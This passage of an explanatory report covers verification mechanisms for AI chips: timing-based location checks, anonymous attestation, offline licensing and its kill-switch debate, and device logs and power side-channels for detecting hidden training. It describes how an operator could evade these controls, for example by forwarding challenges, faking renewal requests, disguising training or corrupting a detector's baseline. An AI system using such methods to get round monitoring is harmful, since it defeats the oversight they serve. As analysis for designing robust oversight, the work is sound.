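A short wait in a queue along the route could explain why the best case is 20 miles and the median is 60. In fibre, 20 miles adds about 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip, and 60 miles adds about 1 millisecond. Accuracy also depends on the number and position of the landmarks. The memo reports an accuracy of 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks and similar results in the United States with 450. IAPS gives a range from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the method.

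A median error of 60 miles also means that half the estimates are off by more than that. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the checks give "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is plausible for telling Singapore from Shenzhen, where a limit of several hundred kilometres is enough, but not for chips close to a border. IAPS cites Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. The memo suggests using more landmarks or satellite positioning in such places and says the accuracy still needs testing.

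The coarse location protects privacy less than supporters suggest. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about what the chip or the customer is doing, "not even where exactly the chip is". He is right that it would not reveal what they are doing, but the location is less vague than he suggests, because the landmarks also see a network address, and few buildings within 60 miles of a given point can house thousands of AI chips. In the memo's design, the first landmark passes the chip's address to the others, and a chip registry could connect the results to an owner.

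IAPS similarly claims that these checks wouldn't allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring" because owners would be making verifiable statements about their own chips. But it also counts a chip as suspicious if it stops reporting its location, and suggests that regulators could investigate or even lock it, so owners wouldn't be free to stay silent.

A less revealing option is to have neighbouring machines check on each other. Mark Tehranipoor, a co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, described a system to Semiconductor Engineering that shows whether machines are still together without showing where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection, which is inconvenient but possible, since some smugglers deal in entire data centres' worth of chips.

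Timing checks also need a live connection, and owners would have to open their firewalls to the landmarks. The original flexHEG design allowed for buildings without a network, and timing checks would not work there.

### Attesting without an identity

Identifiers like these caused a dispute over personal computers more than twenty years ago. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that an industry consortium designed to attest to the software on a PC. Each TPM leaves the factory with a unique endorsement key. If the TPM signed attestations with that key, all the websites and employers that requested them could recognise the same PC and combine their records on it. Privacy groups had already raised this objection in 1999, when Intel gave the Pentium III a serial number that software could read. Intel dropped the feature from later processors.

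The consortium's first solution was an intermediary. The TPM would create a new signing key and show its endorsement key only to the intermediary, which would certify that the new key belonged to a genuine TPM. Verifiers would see only the new key. But *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) objected that the intermediary would have to be highly secure yet online for every transaction. The intermediary and a verifier could also identify any TPM by comparing records.

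Their alternative needs no intermediary when the chip attests. The chip has a secret number *f*. The issuer, for example the chip's maker, confirms that the chip is genuine and signs *f* without seeing it. To attest, the chip computes a pseudonym

*N* = *B*^*f*,

where *B* is a number that both sides know. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from *N* to *f*. The chip then sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the chip holds the issuer's signature on the same *f* that produced *N* but reveals neither the signature nor *f*. The verifier learns that a genuine chip made the statement and has no way to tell which one. The issuer can't tell either.

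The choice of *B* determines whether a chip's pseudonyms can be linked. If the chip uses a new random *B* each time, nobody can tell that two pseudonyms come from the same chip. If *B* comes from a fixed name, such as the verifier's, the chip shows that verifier the same pseudonym every time. A verifier with a different name sees a different pseudonym, so the two verifiers can't match their records.

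The scheme can also reject exposed keys while keeping honest chips anonymous. If an attacker extracts a chip's *f* and it becomes public, verifiers add it to a list. For each attestation, they raise *B* to the power of each *f* on the list and reject the attestation if any result equals *N*.

This works only once verifiers have the stolen key. An attacker who keeps it secret could copy it to a thousand machines, and with a random *B* nobody would notice. Enhanced Privacy ID, a later scheme by Brickell and Li, lets verifiers block a key using a signature made with it, even if they never learn the key.

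This anonymity would protect operators of AI chips less than it protects owners of home computers. A PC usually belongs to one person, so hiding the machine's identity also hides its owner's. A large operator has thousands of chips at one site, and the overseer can normally tell whose site it is from the network address. Anonymous attestation would still hide which chips they are, making it harder to follow a single chip through repair, resale or a move to another site. It would also prevent Nvidia, a cloud customer and a regulator from combining what each of them knows about the same device.

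A verifier with measurements of a chip's physical fingerprint could recognise the chip whatever pseudonym it used. Tee and Happel matched GPUs to their earlier fingerprints with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Ordinary attestations don't include these measurements, but a location check of the kind Tee and Happel propose would.

### Counting chips without identifying them

In the earlier example, an operator with 10,000 chips disables the check on 500 of them. The overseer sends 10,000 challenges and expects an answer from each chip. If nobody can tell whether two answers came from the same chip, the operator can forward the 500 challenges meant for the altered chips to chips that still run the check, which then answer twice. The overseer receives 10,000 valid attestations and sees nothing wrong.

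To count the chips, the overseer needs each one to keep the same pseudonym for a period. The overseer could derive *B* from a label such as "week 41 of 2026". Every chip then has exactly one pseudonym for that week, and the overseer finds only 9,500 different ones. *B* changes the following week, so the overseer can't match the new pseudonyms to the old.

If each chip attests once in each pseudonym period, the pseudonyms reveal only how many chips attested. If chips attest every day but change pseudonym every week, the overseer can follow each chip for a week and see when it was off. Shorter pseudonym periods are therefore more private, provided every working chip has time to respond.

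The label should also be the same for all operators. If each company had its own, two companies could lend each other chips and both count them. A common label would expose this, because a borrowed chip would show up twice under the same pseudonym.

The overseer has to know how many chips to expect from each operator. That total reveals less than a list of serial numbers, but it still has to come from sales records or a registry. If the count is 500 short, the overseer knows how many chips are missing but not which ones. It would have to send inspectors or ask the operator to identify them, so the more intrusive disclosure would happen only after a discrepancy.

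### Disclosure, dependence and expansion

Nvidia's attestation can currently reveal an inventory of the operator's chips, with their firmware versions, network addresses and hours of operation. This is far less than a usage report would reveal, and the 2025 flexHEG report describes a registry of owners and locations as likely to be needed anyway. Using pseudonyms and sending attestations in a daily batch could reduce the disclosure to a count of chips and a list of firmware versions. When an operator outside the United States uses Nvidia's remote service, the records go to an American company, and American authorities may be able to compel it to hand them over.

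Attestation alone creates little dependence, because a chip can run without passing. But the company that issues the certificates gains some power over anyone who needs a pass. *GPU Claims* includes a warning for certificates that are on hold, a form of revocation that the issuer can lift. If a cloud company's customers insist on attestation before they send any data, the company could lose their business during a hold even though the GPU still works. If the law or the firmware required a chip to pass before it could run, attestation would become a licence.

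The risk of expansion is more serious, and there are already signs of it. Nvidia says in its introduction to the remote service that the design allows for more kinds of attestation and more kinds of device. Version 3.0 of the results added the optional field on switch connections. Changes like this can have good technical reasons, and not all of them add information. Version 1.0 of the remote results included the values of any measurements that failed to match, but later versions leave these out.

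Location checking is a bigger change of purpose, since confidential computing was a way to protect customers' data. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia used confidential computing functions, along with signal delays to its own servers, to estimate where chips are. Nvidia first described this as optional software. Voltgrid News reports that in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-American companies that rent out GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies location.

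Anonymous attestation would make some of these later uses harder. A tax office or intelligence agency that obtained the overseer's old records couldn't trace a particular chip through them, because the pseudonyms change every week. But if firmware sets the label that determines *B*, an update could replace the weekly label with a permanent one and make every chip traceable from then on. To prevent that, the hardware itself would have to reject any label that stayed the same for too long.

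## What licence renewal reveals and what refusal can do

Attestation gives an overseer information about a chip, but the chip keeps running whatever the overseer learns. Under offline licensing, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving new licences. The issuer can enforce a rule this way while learning very little, but the operator depends on the issuer for each renewal.

### A licence for one chip and one use

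CNAS and RAND both proposed offline licensing in January 2024. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then designed a deliberately minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips it had already sold.

Each licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, and secure boot prevents the operator from replacing the key.

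When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the signature is valid, the ID matches its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then permanently records the number, adds the licence's cycles to its allowance and begins work. The allowance falls with every cycle, and at zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. If it finds none, it does not compute. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, that would last just under a week.

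The chip needs secure boot, protection against reinstalling old firmware that lacks the licence check, and permanent memory that the operator can't rewrite. According to Petrie, Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has all three, but they don't show how much of that memory is free. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits, each a fuse that the chip can burn once. If it burned one fuse per licence and had 60 to spare, it could accept one licence a month for five years.

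This version has no special protection against physical attack. Petrie accepts the weakness because such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

Petrie designed the 2025 embedded off-switch to resist physical attacks much better. Each of its thousands of small circuits starts with no allowance. Until a valid licence arrives, each circuit blocks a piece of logic that the chip needs, such as a junction that routes data left or right.

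An attacker who disabled a few of these circuits would gain little, because the others would still block their parts of the chip and the computation would go wrong. To use the chip, the attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the logic packed around them. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

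Each circuit needs a source of random numbers and enough logic to check a signature. The issuer's public key is fixed in the wiring, so nobody can change it after manufacture. The design requires a new chip, so it can't be used on chips already in use. The paper reports no prototype.

After a restart, the 2024 chip can start from a licence in its memory, but the 2025 chip has to send out fresh random numbers and wait for licences issued in response. With the 2025 design, the issuer may therefore also learn when the operator restarts its machines.

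### What the date of a renewal reveals

Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of an H100, with a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations. At full use, the licence lasts 2.6 million seconds, or 30 days. If the operator asks for the next licence after 60 days, the issuer can infer that the chip ran at about half its capacity:

average use = licensed operations ÷ (peak rate × time between renewals).

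The request contains no usage data, but the issuer can still work out how busy the chip was. This reveals little about a single chip, but an operator with 10,000 such chips gets permission for 2.6 × 10^25 operations with each round of licences. The issuer therefore knows that the operator can't have finished a training run of 10^26 operations on these chips before the fourth round. The sum of the licences gives an upper limit on everything the operator has computed, which is less detailed than a report on each model but covers all of its work.

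Smaller licences reveal more detail. A 30-day licence gives the issuer one average for the whole period. A licence for one day's work gives an average for about each day, which is enough to show a quiet weekend or the start of a large job.

These estimates can be too high, because in the 2024 design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. If a chip used two-thirds of its licence in 40 days and then restarted, the issuer would calculate 75% use when actual use was 50%.

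Petrie chose clock cycles because they are simple to count and closely follow the time a chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities that a licence could limit, and the choice affects what an observer can infer:

| What the licence limits | What frequent renewals would suggest |
|---|---|
| Clock cycles | The chip is on most of the time |
| Arithmetic operations | The chip is working hard |
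| Data sent to other chips | The chip is part of a large job that runs on many chips |
| Data exchanged with the host computer | The operator is loading training data or saving copies of a model |

Renewing a licence that expires on a fixed date reveals only that the operator still wants to use the chip. But the chip then needs a clock that keeps time while the power is off and that the operator can't slow down or set back.

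### Ways to disclose less

The operator could ask for a new licence every 30 days whether or not the chip had used up the last one. The requests would then reveal no more than renewing a licence with an expiry date does, and the chip wouldn't need a clock.

Lightly used chips would build up spare licences, which their owners could use after a refusal. Petrie calls this stockpiling and suggests that regulators ask for proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more, but this would again reveal how much the chip is used. Regulators would learn less if each licence were tied to a fresh random number, as in the 2025 design, and topped up the allowance to a fixed maximum. An owner could then keep no more than a licence or two in reserve.

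Issuing licences in bulk reduces the number of requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests delivering licences on a physical drive. If the issuer provided 12 monthly licences at a time this way, it would see one request per chip per year and no network address. But a chip with a year's licences can run for at least another year after the issuer decides to stop it, and a thief who took the drive along with the chip could use it for just as long.

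Blind signatures would hide which chip each licence was for. The cryptographer David Chaum invented them in the early 1980s for electronic cash that a bank could issue but not trace. The issuer has a public key, made up of the numbers *n* and *e*, and a private number *d*. All arithmetic is modulo *n*, so only the remainder after dividing by *n* counts. The issuer chooses the keys so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number.

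To get a licence, the operator's computer writes a token *m*, which encodes the chip's ID and a licence number. It then picks a random number *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*, which looks random. The issuer signs this by raising it to the power *d*:

(*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*.

The computer divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. The issuer knows that this operator received, say, 10,000 licences this month, but not which chips they were for.

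The drawback is that the issuer can't control what it signs. It can't read the allowance in a token, so every licence signed with the same key must grant the same allowance. It also can't refuse a licence to a particular stolen chip, and an approved operator could pass licences to smuggled chips. The operator could attach a cryptographic proof that the hidden ID belongs to one of its registered chips, but that would complicate the system. The 2025 circuits also check ECDSA signatures, which are harder to blind.

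Those circuits already offer some anonymity. In the main version of the design, a request consists of random numbers, and the circuits hold no secret or ID that distinguishes one chip from another. The issuer would still learn who sent the request and how many licences they wanted, and would have the same trouble with smuggled chips as under blind signatures.

But random numbers can also hide data, because an owner can't distinguish a random number from an encrypted message. Petrie puts the output at about 10 kilobytes per request and acknowledges that this may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. At that rate, 10,000 chips would send 100 megabytes in each round of requests. A one-terabyte model would take 10,000 rounds to leak, but an encryption key would easily fit in one request.

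Petrie also describes circuits that combine a fixed ID with a licence counter instead of using a random number. An owner could predict and check each licence request, so the requests would have no room for hidden data. However, each request would identify the chip and show how many licences it had used. Each circuit would need about 2,000 fuses to accept daily licences for five years.

### Published lists and the web's experience

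Another approach avoids individual requests, and the web has tried something similar. Websites, like GPUs, have certificates, which the certificate authority that signed them may later revoke. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser queries the authority about one certificate at a time. The authority can instead publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked, which browsers can consult without revealing which one they are checking.

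Apple used OCSP to check software developers' certificates when people opened apps on a Mac. On 12 November 2020, its server stopped responding correctly. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reports that app icons bounced on people's screens for hours without the apps opening. 9to5Mac's *Apple made a huge macOS privacy promise four years ago* explains that a Mac with no internet connection would have skipped the check and opened the app. During the outage, connected Macs kept trying to reach the server.

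The failure also drew attention to what the checks disclosed. According to EFF, an American digital-rights group, each request contained a fingerprint of the developer's certificate and travelled unencrypted. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could see whose software a person was opening and when, as could Apple and the company that hosted its server. The certificate didn't always identify the app, since a developer such as Adobe makes many. But the Tor Project makes almost nothing except the Tor Browser, which people use to hide their activity online, so its certificate showed which app they were opening.

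Apple had a good reason for the checks, which let it block malware by revoking the developer's certificate. After the outage, it stopped logging IP addresses and promised encryption, protection against server failures and a way for users to opt out. 9to5Mac says Apple delivered the encryption but reported in 2024 that there was still no opt-out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) reports that the opt-out promise had disappeared from Apple's support page by 26 September 2023.

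Apple also extended how long a Mac keeps the result of a check from five minutes to 12 hours, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). Like a longer licence, this reduces how often each machine contacts Apple. Apple says in *Safely open apps on your Mac* that it has never combined data from these checks with information about users or their devices, but users cannot verify this.

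Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, went further. It shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and the cost of running the service as another. Each request showed Let's Encrypt which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but Aas points out that an authority could keep it by accident or be legally compelled to collect it.

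Revocation lists can also contain mistakes. Let's Encrypt's *2026.06.03 CRLs Temporarily Missing Revoked Serials* (2026) reports that a database fault temporarily left recently revoked certificates off its published lists. Anyone who relied on those lists could have accepted a revoked certificate.

AI chips could also use revocation lists, but they would have to stop working if no new list arrived. Most OCSP software instead "fails open", meaning it carries on if it gets no answer, according to ISRG, the parent organisation of Let's Encrypt. Web users generally want to know about revoked certificates, whereas an operator whose chips are on a list would prefer that the chips never receive it.

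Suppose the issuer published one signed file a month that gave every chip except those on the list permission for another 2.6 × 10^21 operations. Operators could download the file from any public source, so the issuer wouldn't know who had used it. The 2024 design could accept such a file with modest firmware changes, but the 2025 circuits couldn't, because each accepts only licences issued for a random number it has generated.

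The issuer would give up some control in return. It would no longer know which chips were still in use, and a stolen chip would keep working until someone reported the theft and the issuer published the next list. With individual licences, a thief would have to ask the issuer for permission to keep using the chip.

### When a condition turns a licence into a report

The issuer can demand something besides a request before it renews a licence, and meeting that demand may reveal far more than the request does.

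In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence application could be as simple as an email with a list of chip IDs, but it could also require details of the owner, the location and the purpose of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tying renewal to reports of a chip's activity, its location or its compliance with other limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which chips periodically share certificates of their workloads. Nobody has to approve the work, but a chip loses some of its functions if it doesn't receive confirmation that its certificates arrived.

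If the issuer grants a licence only in exchange for a usage report, the company must report its usage or have its chips shut down. The privacy argument for local enforcement then no longer applies, even though the chip still enforces the rule itself. Other conditions would disclose less, such as a single check that the company is eligible or an attestation of the firmware at each renewal. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, suggests using licences to limit who may use a chip and where, which requires information about the user and the location but not about the computation.

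The distinction is easy to lose over time because the chip checks only the signature on a licence, not what the issuer asked for in return. An issuer could therefore add a question to its application form without changing the hardware or firmware. A law could restrict the questions, but the chip couldn't enforce it. Published lists don't involve an application form, although an issuer could still threaten to list the chips of any operator that refused to send reports.

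### The power to refuse

An issuer can stop a chip by leaving its next renewal request unanswered, so it doesn't need to send a command. Petrie chose this arrangement because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Refusing to renew a licence doesn't stop a chip immediately. A chip that has just received a licence for 2.6 × 10^21 operations can run for another 30 days at full use or 60 days at half use, and longer if it has licences in reserve. Licences for fewer operations let a refusal take effect sooner, but they also reveal more about how the operator uses the chip.

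Opponents call such a mechanism a kill switch, and the description is fair. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists offline licensing among the tools for a global "Compute Pause Button", and Petrie's 2024 paper suggests regulators could delay licences broadly if a frontier system showed very dangerous capabilities. US Representative Bill Foster said in 2025 that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper licence. Supporters want the power to stop chips, so the objection is about who would hold that power and what could go wrong.

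An issuer could use the power to refuse renewals for other ends. For example, threatening to delay renewals might win a concession in a trade dispute without switching off any chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that a general rule would normally be the same for everyone, which makes it hard to target one operator. An issuer can easily target one operator if licences name individual chips.

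Outsiders could also attack the issuer, either by stealing its private key to produce unlimited licences or by destroying every copy of the key, which would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, and different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft wouldn't affect them all.

Renewals can also fail through an ordinary mistake. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt found that some of its own certificates lacked a required field, and it temporarily stopped issuing certificates while it corrected the problem (*2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations due to Lets Encrypt Outage* (2026) reports about two and a half hours of trouble with its cloud databases on 8 May. Websites that already had valid certificates could keep using them. Petrie similarly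 suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or send the messages another way.

### Limits on refusal

A common reply to the kill-switch objection is to divide the power among several issuers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a chip that slows down or stops without ongoing approval, an arrangement it calls "akin to distributing a veto". Vetoes prevent one party from granting licences alone, but they also make refusal easier. If *k* of *n* issuers must sign each licence, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it.

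If five of seven issuers must sign a licence, for example, any three can stop a chip by refusing. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring perhaps two-thirds of regulators to sign, mainly to protect against a stolen key. The rule does that, but it gives much less protection to an operator that fears refusal.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough. All seven would then have to refuse before a chip stopped, but one stolen key or one lenient government could unlock every chip. Requiring four signatures out of seven is a compromise, since it takes four issuers to grant a licence and four to block it. Any rule that needs several signatures also sends the request to several issuers, some of which may be foreign governments.

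Renewal can also be automatic. In a variant of Petrie's 2024 design, the issuer approves certain chips in advance and its server signs their requests immediately. This prevents delays by slow officials and makes it harder to pass off a deliberate refusal as a backlog. But whoever controls the server can turn automatic renewal off. An operator that already holds several months of licences is better protected, though a regulator might not want to issue them for that reason.

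The issuer also has less power if an unlicensed chip slows down instead of stopping. O'Gara and colleagues suggest restricting only one function, such as memory transfers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping a basic set of safe uses always available. If an unlicensed chip could still do small jobs but not exchange data quickly with thousands of others, a hospital with eight chips might barely notice being refused a licence. A company training a frontier model would have to stop, so the kill-switch objection would still apply to the largest developers.

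Slowing the chip also makes it harder to secure. The 2025 design relies on the chip being useless without its licensed circuits. A chip that does some work without a licence needs parts that those circuits don't block, and an attacker could try to get more work out of them.

Courts could provide a further safeguard. O'Gara and colleagues include judicial review among the protections against government overreach. Judicial review would work best with long licences, because an operator with 30 days left on its licence could ask a judge to order a renewal before its chips stopped.

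### What a lapse shows

A lapsed licence is as ambiguous as a missed attestation. The chip may be broken, sold or idle, or someone may have disabled its licence check so that it can run without a licence.

When a licence lapses, the issuer has a reason to investigate the chip. A chip with its checks intact is useless once its licence runs out, so the owner of a working chip has a strong reason to renew. If, hypothetically, 5% of an operator's 10,000 chips broke or went out of service each year, the issuer would expect about 500 lapses a year. If the operator also removed the checks from 500 chips and stopped renewing their licences, the issuer would see 1,000. An honest operator could explain its lapses by producing the broken chips or a record of sale.

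A careful cheat would avoid the problem by continuing to renew. In the simplest form of the 2024 design, the operator emails a list of chip IDs, so it could include the 500 freed chips and ignore the licences that came back. In the main version of the 2025 design, the operator could make up the random numbers, because no device key signs them. In both cases, the issuer's records would look normal. Renewals can therefore help an issuer find missing chips and careless cheats. To learn whether a chip still enforces its rule, the issuer also needs evidence from the chip.

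## What device logs reveal

A device log is one source of such evidence. It could be a single bit that shows whether a sensor has detected tampering, or include copies of the model the chip was training.

### From one bit to a copy of the model

The table gives rough sizes for one H100 over 30 days. The last row assumes a snapshot of the model's weights every ten days. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves.

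| What the log contains | Size | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper flag | 1 bit | Whether a sensor detected an attack |
| A count of restarts | About 10 bits | How often the chip started up |
| A running total of operations | About 72 bits | How hard the chip worked over the month |
| Power draw, once a second | 2.6 million readings | When the chip worked and often what kind of work it did |
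| Fingerprints of the programs run | 256 bits per program | Which known programs ran |
| Snapshots of model weights | Up to 240 GB | Part of the model itself |

A log's size is only a rough guide to how much it reveals. A 256-bit fingerprint identifies a public program exactly, because anyone with a copy can compute the same fingerprint. A private program's fingerprint matches nothing the log's reader has, so it shows only which chips ran the same program. The operator could hide even that by making a trivial change to each copy.

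The first three logs reveal little about the work a chip did. A tamper flag doesn't show when the attack happened or what the attacker did next. A total of 1.3 × 10^21 operations shows that the chip ran at about half its capacity, but it could have been training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the climate. The total also doesn't show whether the chip ran one job or a thousand.

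But an overseer can learn more from a simple log by reading it often. Reading a running total every second, for example, produces a record of utilisation over time. The overseer can also compare chips. Those in a large training run do similar amounts of work, so if 10,000 chips report almost the same total, they were probably working on one job. A rule that lets an overseer see totals should therefore specify how often the overseer may read them, and whether they cover single chips or a whole site.

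### What power readings give away

During training, chips repeatedly process a batch of examples, calculate how the model's weights should change and update them. In a large run, the chips draw less power while they exchange results, so the power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference, which means using a finished model, doesn't produce this regular pattern.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested how well a classifier could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. The researchers recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Five seconds of readings were almost as good as 30, so a month's log could give a detailed timeline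 of when each chip was training. When training was disguised in a way the classifier had not seen before, accuracy fell to as low as 43%.

A chip's power draw alone can reveal what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They sampled the current ten million times a second, but using 256 times fewer samples made little difference.

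The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because it causes a brief dip in power. The best of four disguises mixed ordinary inference with short bursts of training that changed only a small add-on to the model. The improved classifier detected this disguise 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

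A power trace can distinguish stages of inference. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a detector on the supply current of one H200 running the work its operator had declared. When trained only on a model generating text, the detector flagged every recording of the same model reading prompts and every recording of the idle chip. When trained on all the declared work, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recording, some only five seconds long, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson used a single small model, so the results may not carry over to a busy commercial service.

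Measurements of a whole building contain less detail. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's power draw and searched it for the regular cycle that training produces. They detected at least 96% of runs that the operator did not try to hide, provided that the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. Other work with a similar cycle would also trigger their method. Averaging the readings over an hour would be an easy way to make a power log more private, because it would remove the cycle and leave only the building's energy use.

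Unlike these studies, *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify the model a chip was running. It recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 about seven times a second while the chip ran eight public language models from four families. Its classifier identified the right family from two minutes of readings 89% of the time on average. Within two of the families, it also correctly identified design details such as the number of layers.

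The readings in *Detecting Hidden ML Training* contain no weights, training data or settings, which is why the paper calls them "privacy-preserving". The A40 results show that they can still reveal which model a customer is using. But the classifier was trained on other recordings of the same eight models, the largest of which had about three billion parameters. Recognising a familiar model on one chip is much easier than working out the design of a secret model that runs on thousands of chips.

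Chaudhuri and colleagues reported an attack in which one customer spied on another who shared the same GPU. Nvidia told them that users should turn telemetry off for sensitive work, including confidential computing. A log that other customers can't read would prevent this kind of spying, but whoever opened the log could make the same inferences.

### What network traffic gives away

Chips in a cluster also communicate differently in training and inference. According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), training creates many medium-to-large flows of data at once, whereas inference relies on smaller messages that have to arrive quickly. The paper is about making this communication efficient and doesn't test a way to detect training, but a record of message sizes would probably help to identify it.

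A log of traffic between the data centre and its users would be much more intrusive. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper can infer the topic of a conversation with an AI model from the sizes and timings of encrypted packets, because the model sends its answer in small pieces as it writes. *NetEcho* (2025) reviews earlier work in which researchers recognised particular models from the gaps between these pieces, and recovered about 70% of conversation topics. Adding meaningless data to disguise the packet sizes helps, but some companies do this only for their web chatbots.

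A log of every packet would give its reader the same clues, even if the contents stayed encrypted, but an hourly count of bytes would not. Records from inside the model can reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that reconstructed users' text from a record of which experts a mixture-of-experts model had used.

### Fixing a log now and opening it later

An operator can keep a log private and still prove later that it has not changed the log. One method is to chain fingerprints together. For each new entry *E*, the chip computes

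new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, *E*),

where "hash" is the function that produces fingerprints. The chip stores or signs the latest fingerprint, which depends on every entry so far. If the operator alters an old entry, the chain no longer leads to that fingerprint. Gloria Z describes how servers already use this method to record the software they load at startup.

Checking one entry in a chain means following the chain from there to the end, which is awkward for an auditor who wants to see only that entry. A Merkle tree makes this much easier. The chip fingerprints each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair. It repeats the pairing and fingerprinting until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 rounds of pairing.

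To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator shows the auditor the entry and the 20 fingerprints needed to compute the root from it. The auditor repeats the 20 steps and checks that the result matches the root. The 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes in total. A log with one reading per second for a month would need 22 fingerprints per proof.

Short entries can be guessed from their fingerprints. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so a reading to the nearest watt has only about 700 possible values. Anyone with the reading's fingerprint could compute the fingerprint of each value and find the match. The chip must therefore add a secret random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. The operator reveals that number only when it opens the entry.

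A commitment prevents later changes to a record but doesn't make the original record true. Kimpson shows how an operator could corrupt a record at the start, by secretly running training while the verifier records examples of permitted work. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 samples used to set his alarm threshold stopped the detector from catching one kind of hidden training. The added stretches caused no extra false alarms, so the verifier would have had no warning.

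### Proving a total without showing the entries

Sometimes the overseer needs to know only that a total is below a limit. The chip can commit to each entry *x* in a form that allows anyone to add up entries they can't see:

*C* = *g*^*x* × *k*^*r*.

Here *r* is a secret random number, and *g* and *k* are public elements of a mathematical group like the one used for anonymous attestation. Multiplying the commitments to two entries, *x* and *y*, gives

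*g*^(*x* + *y*) × *k*^(*r* + *s*),

where *s* is the random number for *y*. This is a valid commitment to the sum, *x* + *y*. The overseer can multiply any number of commitments in this way to get a commitment to the total, *X*, without learning *X* or any of the entries.

The operator must then prove that *X* is no more than the limit, *L*. It writes the difference, *L* − *X*, in binary and commits to each digit. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together make up the difference. If *X* were over the limit, the difference would be negative and the operator couldn't write it this way. For a limit of 10^26 operations, 87 binary digits are enough. The overseer learns only that the total is within the limit.

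A total for a group of chips doesn't show how many operations went into any one training run. A large data centre will eventually pass 10^26 operations whatever its chips are doing, so the operator has to assign the operations to separate jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests "compute accounting", in which the operator proves that none of its jobs was part of a run over the limit, and that the jobs together account for the whole capacity of its data centres, leaving none for a hidden run.

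Proving more detailed claims takes more computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), researchers can now prove that a particular model produced an answer, and can prove each step of a training run and combine the proofs into one certificate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data led to the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either, such as whether the data included banned material, and get a proven answer without seeing the data.

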